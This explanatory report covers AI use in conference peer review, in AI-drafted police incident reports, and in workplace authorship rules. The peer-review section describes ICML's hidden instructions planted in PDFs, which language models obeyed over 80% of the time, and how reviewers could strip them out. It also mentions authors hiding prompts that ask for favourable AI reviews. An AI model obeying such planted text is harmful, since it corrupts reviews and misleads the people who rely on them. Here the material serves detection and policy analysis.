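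Reviewers who use AI may be worse at filtering out heavily AI-generated papers. Pangram classed 17% of the workshop's 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers, the organizers could compare an AI-generated review with a human-written one. The AI-generated reviews' recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 24 papers, but it favors the submissions that the NeurIPS rule is meant to keep out.

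The organizers want authors to know what is in their papers and be able to defend it, but did not propose a ban on AI writing. They suggested publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names once review is over, as ICLR already does. When they asked for permission to print the highest-scoring abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused.

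## Peer reviews at ICML and other conferences

Peer reviewers read a paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. They can still find the mistakes in a paper that AI wrote, but if AI wrote the reviews as well, it is possible that nobody has checked the paper. Many journals and conferences therefore restrict reviewers' use of AI, sometimes more tightly than authors'. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because an author of each had used AI to review other people's work after agreeing not to.

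### Why an AI-written review matters more

At ICML, reviewers report to an area chair, a researcher who manages the reviews of a set of papers and recommends which to accept. The 2026 conference had 24,661 submissions and 1,728 area chairs, or about 14 papers each, so an area chair can't recheck every proof and experiment. If a reviewer reports that the experiments support the main claim, the area chair has to assume the reviewer looked at them.

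Area chairs also treat the reviews of a paper as independent opinions. If two of three reviewers paste in answers from the same chatbot, the area chair has fewer than three independent opinions.

However, human reviewers can miss errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted, while GPT-4, a 2023 model, could find some flaws. Some conferences now use AI reviewers openly. AAAI, a general AI conference, added AI-generated reviews to the human ones in 2026 and left the decisions to people. Open use lets area chairs take into account that AI wrote a review, which they can't do when a reviewer passes it off as their own.

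### What journals and conferences ask of reviewers

*Use of AI by Reviewers*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI. They must also keep the manuscript confidential and should disclose any AI use to the journal.

The policies vary widely. According to Kim and colleagues, the computer-vision conference CVPR bans reviewers from using AI. *Nature*, *PNAS* and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery allow AI help only with language. NeurIPS 2025 also let reviewers use AI to understand unfamiliar concepts. ICLR 2026 did not explicitly forbid any kind of help, but required reviewers to disclose all of it, "whether cosmetic or not".

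Even specialists disagree about what these policies mean. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists ICLR 2026 and the publisher Taylor & Francis among those that allow AI only for polishing. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote both papers.

Other rules are mainly about confidentiality. *A new chapter for JACMP*, from a medical physics journal, lets authors use AI if they disclose it but prohibits reviewers from entering any manuscript content into a chatbot. Since 2023, NIH has barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques.

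Few reviewers declare AI use when asked. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has asked since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined 13 of its journals up to May 2025 and found that no more than 0.9% of reviewers at any of them declared AI use. They suspect underreporting, and note that the journals' guidance forbids such use. Reviewers who truthfully declare it may therefore be admitting that they broke the rules.

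### Two policies at ICML

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. Before the next conference, its organizers surveyed past reviewers about which rule to adopt. Only 74 of 500 people replied to one survey. About 40% of them strongly preferred a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field, so they announced two rules.

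Policy A banned AI use, except inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest points to raise, outline the review or write it.

Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred Policy A, 33.9% preferred Policy B and 49.9% accepted either. The organizers did not assign Policy A to anyone who preferred Policy B, but they still needed 63% of all reviewers to work under Policy A. Only about a quarter of those reviewers had preferred it. Most of the rest had accepted either policy, and 486 were late recruits who had to follow Policy A.

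Some reviewers probably accepted Policy A reluctantly. If a paper's authors insisted on it, every one of them who was also a reviewer had to be willing to follow it. A researcher who liked using AI might have agreed to review without it because a co-author wanted human reviews for their paper. That is a fair exchange, even if the researcher didn't want the rule.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML enforced Policy A with a hidden-instruction test. The organizers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added text to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.

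A chatbot given the PDF also reads the hidden instruction and will often follow it. If the reviewer then pastes the chatbot's answer into the review form, the review will contain the two phrases. ICML's software searched the reviews for these phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

An honest reviewer might use a few of the dictionary's phrases by chance, but is very unlikely to use both of the phrases drawn for that paper. Suppose a review contains eight phrases from the dictionary. The chance that the first phrase drawn is one of them is 8 in 170,000, and the chance that the second is another of them is 7 in 169,999, so the chance of both is about 1 in 516 million. Policy A covered roughly 53,000 reviews, so the chance of even one such coincidence among them would be about 1 in 10,000.

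The figure of eight is an assumption, but the result matches the error rate ICML published. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review at 0.0001. This is the family-wise error rate, a much stricter standard than a 0.01% false positive rate for each review, which would produce about five wrong flags in 53,000 reviews.

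A smaller dictionary makes chance matches more likely. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* was the basis for ICML's method, also tested a simpler version that told the AI to open its review with one of 1,200 possible phrases. With 53,000 reviews, up to 44 honest reviewers could have used the chosen phrase by chance.

Random phrases also protect people who happen to write like a chatbot. Rao and colleagues point out that a test based on writing style could flag such a person repeatedly, whereas a random draw doesn't depend on style. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the difference as testing whether a prohibited process occurred instead of whether a text looks AI-generated. The detector scores that NeurIPS used to reject 178 position papers are evidence only of how the text looks.

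The figure of 0.0001 accounts only for coincidental matches. A match shows that the paper almost certainly went into a language model and that some of the output reached the review, but not how much work the reviewer did. A reviewer who read the paper closely, then uploaded it with a finished draft and asked for better English, could fail the test, and so could one who never read the paper. Both broke Policy A, but only the second left the paper unchecked. The ICML chairs acknowledged this by saying that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

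### The penalties

The test identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers, and everything they had written, because the test had identified more than half of their reviews. Area chairs had to look for replacements partway through the process.

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, under its reciprocal reviewing system, which requires each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. If that person's reviews contained a match, ICML rejected the submission. The rejected papers belonged to 398 reviewers. The other 108 reviewers with matches had no paper rejected because they were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

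Two reviewers could therefore do the same thing and get very different penalties. Co-authors who had reviewed honestly, or had not reviewed at all, also lost their paper over someone else's conduct. ICML can answer that the authors owed the conference a proper review in return for having their own paper reviewed, and that it has little other leverage over volunteers. That justifies a serious penalty, but a temporary ban on the reviewer would have been better targeted. The chairs later thanked the reviewers who had written to admit they were at fault.

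### Why 1% is a floor

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews and 1.5% of those under Policy A. The true share of Policy A reviews that involved AI must be higher, because the test worked only if the reviewer uploaded the PDF itself, the model read and obeyed the hidden text, and the reviewer left both phrases in the review. In ICML's trials, most leading models obeyed the hidden text more than 80% of the time. The test would miss anyone who asked a chatbot about the paper but wrote the review alone. It would also miss anyone who knew about the test and removed the hidden text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

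Kim and colleagues report that the test matched only about 2.9% of the reviews written under Policy B, although 91.5% of the Policy B reviewers who answered a later survey said they had used AI. Most of that use was legitimate and of a kind the test was not designed to find.

In the same anonymous survey, 165 of 732 Policy A reviewers (22.5%) admitted using AI despite the ban. If the same share of the 53,000 reviews involved AI, that would be nearly 12,000 reviews, about 15 times as many as ICML found. The true share may be higher, because the survey excluded the people ICML had caught and conscientious reviewers were more likely to answer it. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, the detector from the position-paper case. It classed only 52.2% of the reviews of Policy A papers as human-written. The rest include reviews that AI had only edited, which Policy A also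 forbade.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. The second excuse is more plausible under Policy B, where 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules explicitly prohibited. Policy B, which permitted some AI use, was evidently no easier to follow than a ban.

### Reviewers who found the text at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers from sharing anything about a submission with "unsanctioned LLMs", though they may use chatbots for background research. Its organizers adopted a similar hidden-instruction test after Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared the method with them. During the review period, scheduled for 29 May to 25 June (NeurIPS, 2026), some reviewers found the hidden text and drew the wrong conclusion.

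One of them was Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover. He sometimes converts papers from PDF to Microsoft Word, which can make hidden text visible. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he initially rejected the first of the eight papers he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He withdrew the accusation after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online.

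His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors hide instructions in their papers to get favorable reviews from AI. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that such prompts had even appeared in published papers. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize the paper, but it could tell only those who wrote in. Auer warned that others might have rejected papers without realizing that the organizers were responsible for the text.

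Auer also objected to the test in principle, arguing that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey who found the text in all four papers she reviewed and in her own, called it a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah, who designed ICML's test, replied that it had received "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. He is not a neutral source, but several people in the ICML survey also praised the test. They also called it "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

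The harm to authors is a stronger objection than the insult to reviewers. Conferences already check reviewers for conflicts of interest and collusion without destroying their trust. But when a reviewer rejects a paper because of hidden text the organizers added, the author has done nothing wrong and may never learn the reason. NeurIPS could have prevented most such mistakes by telling every reviewer in advance that it might add hidden text. It said that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective. That is partly true, but ICML found 795 reviews with a method that was already public.

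The phrases used at NeurIPS are another concern. The Transmitter gives two examples, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", and an honest reviewer could easily write the second. ICML's error rate was tiny because it drew a random pair of phrases for each paper from a very large dictionary. If NeurIPS reused a few stock phrases across many papers, that error rate would not apply, and a match would be much weaker evidence.

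### The estimate for ICLR 2026

The most widely repeated figure on AI reviewing comes from a company that sells a detector. In November 2025, Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that Pangram had classed 15,899 of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated, and that over half showed some AI involvement. (Emi gives the total as 70,000 reviews, of which 15,899 would be nearly 23%, so one of these numbers is presumably rounded.)

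As a check, the company ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022, written before ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that few of the 15,899 reviews were written entirely by humans. It doesn't show that AI wrote all of them from scratch, because the check didn't test the software on mixtures of human and AI writing.

Saha and colleagues tested such mixtures and concluded that the 21% probably includes reviews in which AI played only a part. When they had AI polish human-written reviews, Pangram labeled 3.1% of the results as AI-generated. Even if all the other ICLR reviewers had used AI to polish their reviews, this error would account for only two or three of the 21 percentage points.

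A larger uncertainty comes from reviewers who form their own judgments, note their main points and have AI write them up. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, AI expanded notes of about 160 words into reviews of nearly 700. A detector may class such a review as fully AI-generated, but although AI wrote most of the words, a person made the judgments. In the ICML survey, 22.8% of Policy B reviewers said they had used AI to expand notes into full text.

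Emi argues that the AI was supplying judgment as well as wording, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. This is possible, since chatbots tend to flatter. But reviewers who rely on AI may be less expert or more generous to begin with.

The estimate is therefore better evidence of how many reviews AI phrased than of how many papers went unread. It also doesn't count violations, since ICLR allowed reviewers some use of AI. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) surveys the research and lists a second estimate, with a similar figure of about 20% for ICLR in 2025 and about 12% for the journal *Nature Communications*. That estimate also comes from detection software, so it may have the same weakness.

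### What happened after a ban

The American Association for Cancer Research barred reviewers for its journals from using generative AI in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 29,544 sets of reviewer comments submitted to ten of those journals from 2021 to 2024, so the periods before and after the ban can be compared. The detector flagged four of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT, a false positive rate of 0.03%.

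Detections in reviewer comments rose throughout most of 2023, then fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter, after the ban. According to the study's abstract, they dropped by more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is only 26%. Detections then rose again. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the 46 flagged just before the ban.

The ban seems to have had at most a brief effect. With counts this small, a fall of 12 could easily be chance. But AI use was rising everywhere, and it might have risen faster without the ban. The detector flagged 23% of the abstracts that authors submitted in 2024, almost five times the share for reviewer comments. Because authors and reviewers have different reasons to use AI, we can't attribute that gap to the ban. A proper test would need similar journals that had no ban.

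ICML's organizers moved a random 10% of the papers whose authors had allowed Policy B (1,686 papers) to Policy A, the no-AI rule. They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy to one of the two. Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews from reviewers assigned to Policy A as human-written, compared with 35.4% from those assigned to Policy B. The no-AI rule therefore changed behavior, even though many reviewers broke it. When Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had not used AI for their reasons, 61.7% mentioned the policy.

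The stricter rule made almost no difference to papers' acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to Policy A and 26.5% of those left under Policy B, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

This result doesn't show that AI-written reviews are harmless. The experiment compared a ban with a rule that allowed limited help, and the share of human-written reviews differed by only about 13 percentage points. If AI raised the score by half a point in each affected review, the average would rise by only about 0.06, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The quality ratings also don't reliably show whether anyone checked the papers. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding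 useful information.

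## Police incident reports

An incident report is a police officer's written account of an arrest, a crime or a car crash. Like a witness statement, it records what one person saw and did. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Several companies now sell software that drafts them, often from body camera recordings. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse such reports. California and Utah allow them if they carry a notice and an officer's signature, and in most of the country each police department decides for itself.

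### How a criminal case uses the report

As in the King County example, prosecutors rely on the report to decide on charges. Judges use it to decide whether there was probable cause (sufficient grounds for the arrest), and officers use it to refresh their memories for trial. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that the report matters most in misdemeanors and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation. The report also influences plea bargains and sentences.

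Defense lawyers also use the report to challenge an officer's testimony. Suppose an officer's report says that a suspect reached "toward" his waistband, and the officer testifies at trial that he reached "into" it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) uses this example to show how much a small error can matter, since "toward" describes an ambiguous movement and "into" suggests a man going for a gun. A defense lawyer can read out the report and ask the officer to explain the change. If software drafted the report, the officer can answer that the software chose the word. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes these products, points out that this answer is hard to disprove if nobody kept the draft.

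### From camera audio to a draft

The best-known product is Draft One, which Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras, introduced in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and the officer enters a few facts, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. The software then sends the transcript, with Axon's instructions, to a language model from OpenAI. The model returns a narrative in a standard order: background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions, and the grounds for suspicion. The draft has bracketed gaps for details the officer should add, but the officer can delete them instead. After editing, the officer signs an acknowledgment and copies the text into the department's records.

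The version of Draft One that EFF examined in 2025 does not analyze the video. If a suspect reached for his waistband and nobody mentioned it aloud, the model has no record of it. The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, therefore trained officers to describe their actions and observations aloud while recording. This improves the drafts, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the recording. If the officer shouts "he's reaching into his waistband," the draft will probably include that claim, even if the video is unclear.

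To discourage careless approval, Axon lets departments require a minimum amount of officer-written text or have the software insert deliberate errors for the officer to find. FAS doubts that the planted errors work well, because they are unlike those AI tends to make. In Heber City, Utah, Draft One picked up audio from a Disney film playing in the background and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. Any reader would notice that error but might miss a subtler one, such as "into" in place of "toward."

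### Refusal in King County and a narrower ban in San Diego

In a September 2024 memo, the King County prosecutor's office said it would not accept "any police narratives that were produced with the assistance of AI." The office doesn't employ police officers, but they need it to bring charges, so the refusal gives them a strong reason to comply.

The memo is also meant to protect officers from certifying errors they missed. FAS notes that defense lawyers can raise such a mistake for years, whenever the officer testifies, even if it was irrelevant to the original case. Officers also make mistakes in reports they write themselves, but they are less likely to list a colleague who was never at the scene.

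San Diego's police department bars officers from using unapproved AI in reports. The rule only restricts which software officers can use, so the department could approve a drafting program without changing the rule. It still addresses a real problem, because officers can use public chatbots even if their department hasn't bought any AI software. FAS recommends that every department forbid officers from using public chatbots, mainly to protect confidential information.

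### The laws in Utah and California

Utah acted first, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires more:

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Software covered | Any generative AI | AI that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |
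| Notice | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A fixed sentence, and the name of every AI program used |
| Officer certifies | Having read and reviewed the report "for accuracy" | Having reviewed it, and that its facts are "true and correct" |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | Kept for as long as the report |
| Audit trail | None required | Who used the AI, and which recordings it drew on |

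California requires police reports written with AI to state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The wording is the same whether AI wrote the whole report or a single paragraph. To find out which, a reader has to get the first draft and compare it with the final report.

Being able to compare the AI draft with the signed report is the most useful part of the law. If the draft has "toward" and the signed report has "into," a defense lawyer can ask why the officer changed it. Under the law, a draft "shall not constitute an officer's statement," so the lawyer can't simply present the AI's wording as something the officer said. This seems fair, because the officer may have read the word and rejected it.

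California's law covers AI that works from recordings or dictation, so it may not apply to an officer who types notes into ChatGPT and pastes the answer into a report. Utah's broader definition would cover that officer. California also requires departments to keep the first draft but not later ones, and an officer may be able to generate several drafts and choose one. The text of California's law sets no penalty, while Utah's law requires departments to warn officers that they may face discipline. California's text also includes no rule on whether a court can use a report that lacks the notice.

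The California Public Defenders Association sponsored SB 524, while police groups objected to its administrative burden. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 524*, late amendments narrowed the audit trail and added the provision on officers' statements.

No third state seems to have passed a comparable law by late 2026, and FAS names only these two. According to *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), Texas and Colorado have broader AI laws that affect the police but do not focus on report writing. Three Wyoming departments were testing AI in August 2026 without any state rule on disclosure or drafts. Jones (2026) reported in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of the state's departments use AI and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

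The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making each police department publish which safeguards its software offered and whether the department required them, ignored them or let officers switch them off. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House killed it on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

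### Software that kept no draft

Axon's Draft One, the leading AI product for writing police reports, could not have complied with SB 524 when California was debating the bill. An EFF investigation published in July 2025, based on police records and Axon's manuals, found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor later versions. Once an officer had pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, nobody could tell which words came from the AI.

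An Axon product manager told a panel that the company did not store the AI's draft "by design," because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, saying nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas Draft One gives the officer text they did not write. EFF has the better argument, because the AI's draft shows what the officer was given and whether they corrected it, while an officer's own discarded drafts show only how they reached the final wording.

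Departments also struggled to find out which reports involved AI. They could choose whether reports carried a disclosure, and departments that left it out had no text to search for. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. The police in Frederick, Colorado, had to rely on Axon to identify theirs. A company representative first said there was no filter for such reports, then exported the data from Axon's internal records. Axon also told Frederick about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards against unread drafts at least three times.

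After Newsom signed SB 524, EFF wrote that Axon would have to change Draft One or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon said it was committed to complying with state law, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Fresno's police department, an early adopter of the technology, said its system already produced disclosures and audit trails and needed only a small change to put the disclosure on every page. If Fresno was right, its system either already kept first drafts or had an audit trail that fell short of the new law.

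None of this helps when an officer uses a public chatbot and doesn't mention it. FAS describes a federal immigration agent who used ChatGPT to produce reports, and a judge said this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports." In Seattle, an employee allegedly drafted internal conduct reports with AI and presented the text as their own. A department that keeps every draft from its approved software may still have no record of either kind of case.

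### A disclosure that freed a suspect

In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man accused of drunk driving after reading a disclosure that AI had helped write the arrest report. According to Hatchett's *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), the judge said the report made it impossible to determine probable cause. The state trooper had used Truleo, a competitor of Draft One. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) says the judge dismissed the charges, but ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) says the case could still return to court.

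The same judicial officer also cited a lack of information about AI's role in a domestic violence case. Prosecutors then sent police agencies proposed wording for their disclosures, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

A bare notice that AI helped write a police report gives a judge a reason to doubt the report but no way to settle the doubt. A draft kept in a police database is little help at a first hearing. The notices required in Utah and California could have the same problem. A more useful notice would identify what the officer personally observed, which parts the AI drafted, and what material it used. Without those details, officers may decide it is safer not to disclose AI use, as witnesses might after *Godwin v Godwin*.

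### The Manchester trial

Departments buy this software mainly to save time. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Axon's advertised figure of 82% less time spent on reports came from officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, estimating their own savings.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether Draft One saves officers time in Manchester. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time from opening a report to submitting it. They found no significant difference across 755 reports. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, had expected it to save time.

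The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a margin of error of about 78 minutes either way. Some reports stayed open for many hours, and the clock presumably kept running while officers answered other calls. Among reports finished within four hours, which took about 50 minutes in the comparison group, officers with AI took 2 minutes longer on average, with a margin of about 8 minutes. This result can't rule out a saving of 5 minutes but is hard to reconcile with one of 40. A comparison covering 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

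The trial covered one department and used software built on GPT-4, which is now a very old model. Better models might write better drafts, but the researchers' explanation for the result doesn't depend on the quality of the writing. Officers already had templates for common incidents, and much of the work is entering details about each person and piece of property into separate fields. Draft One did not fill in those fields.

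*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of the officers who had used the software said in a survey afterwards that it had saved them time. Some may have been right, since an average of zero can hide savings for some officers and losses for others. But nearly half is a lot for a tool with no measurable benefit overall, and editing a draft may just feel easier than writing one from scratch. Departments therefore shouldn't rely on testimonials to judge whether the software saves time.

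Manchester and Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One in 2024, and Anchorage found that it saved no time, Techdirt reported. In a pilot in England, a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by Adams that the ACLU published.

### Whether officers and supervisors catch errors

Every rule that permits AI drafts relies on the officer to correct them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. According to an FAS memo, the officers missed many of the problems, including an obvious one, a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo gives no error rates. The officers also had nothing at stake in the exercise and no training in editing AI text.

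Supervisors are the next check. Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 reviewers with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports. The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

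The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because accuracy was one of six qualities the reviewers rated. A gap that large had a 3.8% probability of arising by chance, but with six independent tests there is about a 26% chance that at least one will fall below 5% by luck. The ratings also measured how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they matched the recordings. The approval rates are more worrying for oversight, because supervisors rated the AI reports as less complete but did not reject them more often. They were not approving reports automatically, since they sent back most of both kinds.

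There seems to be no published experiment on whether reading an AI draft changes what an officer remembers, although chatbots have amplified false memories in experiments with witnesses. It is plausible but unproven that an officer who reads an error in a draft will come to remember it as fact. Researchers could test this fairly easily by putting officers through a staged incident, giving half of them a draft with a planted error, and questioning everyone a month later.

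### Recordings compared with memory

The best argument for drafting from a recording is that the recording preserves what people said. An officer writing at the end of a shift may misquote a threat or put two questions in the wrong order, while the audio will have the correct words and order. In its own study, Axon found that Draft One's reports had better terminology and coherence than officers' reports and were about as complete and neutral. Adams and colleagues mention this result but say it needs independent checking.

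However, a draft can contain details that are not in the recording. In one of the Carnegie Mellon tests, the AI wrote that an assault victim had refused to go to a medical facility. The material it was given stated only that the victim had not gone. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a witness statement in which AI added that a woman was "of average height and brown hair," although nobody had described her in the interview. Both additions sound like ordinary police prose, so an editor could easily miss them.

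Even a draft without such additions would still be open to Stanley's objection that the prosecutor loses the officer's memory as separate evidence. To preserve that evidence, the officer has to give an account before reading the AI's version.

Departments could use both memory and recording by having officers write a short account unaided, then correct it against the transcript and keep both versions. FAS likewise suggests that departments decide whether officers may see AI text before writing down their own observations. Writing an account first would take longer than editing a finished draft, but if the Manchester result holds elsewhere, AI drafts save little time anyway.

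## Messages, documents and safety reports inside companies and laboratories

In 2026, several companies adopted human-authorship rules, mostly because employees were sending each other long AI-generated texts that the senders had barely read. A few employers forbid AI in internal messages, while others let staff draft with AI if they can defend the result. AI developers write reports on how their own models behave and how dangerous the models are. Governments and the public rely on these reports, but no rule seems to require that a person write them.

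### Company rules

The head of a technology recruiting firm banned AI-written internal messages after employees flooded her with them, according to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider.

Other companies are less strict. *Är du en ”meat proxy”?* (Mats, 2026), a Swedish newsletter, summarizes a Business Insider report of 6 September on writing rules at Clay, the travel app Polarsteps and the HR software company Leapsome. Polarsteps requires staff to be open about using AI and to make sure the final text reflects their own reasoning. Leapsome's principle is roughly that whoever sends a text must be able to stand behind every word.

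*There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Alpert, 2026) sets out Clay's rule, which is similar to Leapsome's. Alpert published it on 25 June as a policy for engineers, and by 19 August it covered the whole company and job applicants preparing written work for interviews. Under the rule, authors should spend more time on a document than its readers will, and if they have turned a short prompt into a long text, they should consider sending the prompt instead. If a colleague asks what a line means, the author may not tell them to ignore it because AI wrote it. Staff may still pass on raw AI output if they clearly label it.

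The rules are meant to stop writers from saving time by taking up their readers' time, which the NeurIPS chairs complained of. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has made the same complaint about unreviewed AI output sent to coworkers. In Mats's example, an employee saves 30 minutes by having AI turn a short prompt into three pages, which then take six colleagues half an hour each to read. This slightly overstates the harm from AI, since the colleagues would also have needed time to read three pages written by a person. The loss is the extra time they spend because the text is longer or less clear than it should be.

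Suppose an engineer types five bullet points, has a chatbot expand them into a two-page plan, reads the plan and agrees with all of it. The recruiting firm would not let the engineer send it as a message. Polarsteps would apparently allow it if the engineer mentioned the chatbot. Clay and Leapsome would allow it without a label, though Clay might suggest sending the bullet points instead.

The evidence that these rules help is thin and comes from the companies themselves. Alpert reports that people across Clay asked for the policy, that it went viral on LinkedIn and that many outsiders described the same problems. This is good evidence that the complaint is common, but it does not show that documents at Clay have improved.

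Employees who are open about using AI can also lose their supervisors' trust. Tangermann describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI, but weren't judging the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. A real manager would also see the work, which might narrow the gap. Still, a gap this large gives staff a good reason to hide their AI use from an employer that asks about it, a problem Clay avoids by not asking.

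### Restrictions on thinking with AI

The GPAI Policy Lab restricts some uses of AI even when they produce no text for anyone else to read, because it worries that daily use could weaken the judgment its staff need for their work. Staff may not delegate value judgments to AI, use it at work to manage emotions or relationships, or turn to it as the first step in a task that requires reasoning. They must also stop after 90 minutes with AI on the same high-stakes topic if they have not talked to a person about it.

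These rules can produce the opposite result from a human-authorship rule. They would seem to allow an analyst to work out an argument in handwritten notes and then have AI write the memo, but not to ask AI for an argument and then write every word of the memo alone.

The 90-minute limit is the easiest restriction to check but probably the hardest to defend. Someone who drafts an argument, has AI criticize it and rewrites it several times could easily pass 90 minutes and finish with a better argument. The limit treats that person the same as someone who spent the time being flattered. For the other restrictions, the Lab relies on staff to notice warning signs in themselves and each other. An employee who notices one is supposed to continue the task without AI and talk to a colleague or manager.

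The Lab calls the policy a first version and has invited criticism. It based the rules partly on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and argues that too much caution would do less harm than too little. Research on whether writing without AI improves thinking is still limited, so the policy's benefits are uncertain, though a small organization risks little by trying it.

### First drafts at Columbia

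John Hewitt's research group at Columbia University has a stricter rule for text. Its *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires a person to write the first draft of everything from papers to Slack messages. Members may use AI on later drafts and for help with diagrams, and Hewitt expects them to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for coding.

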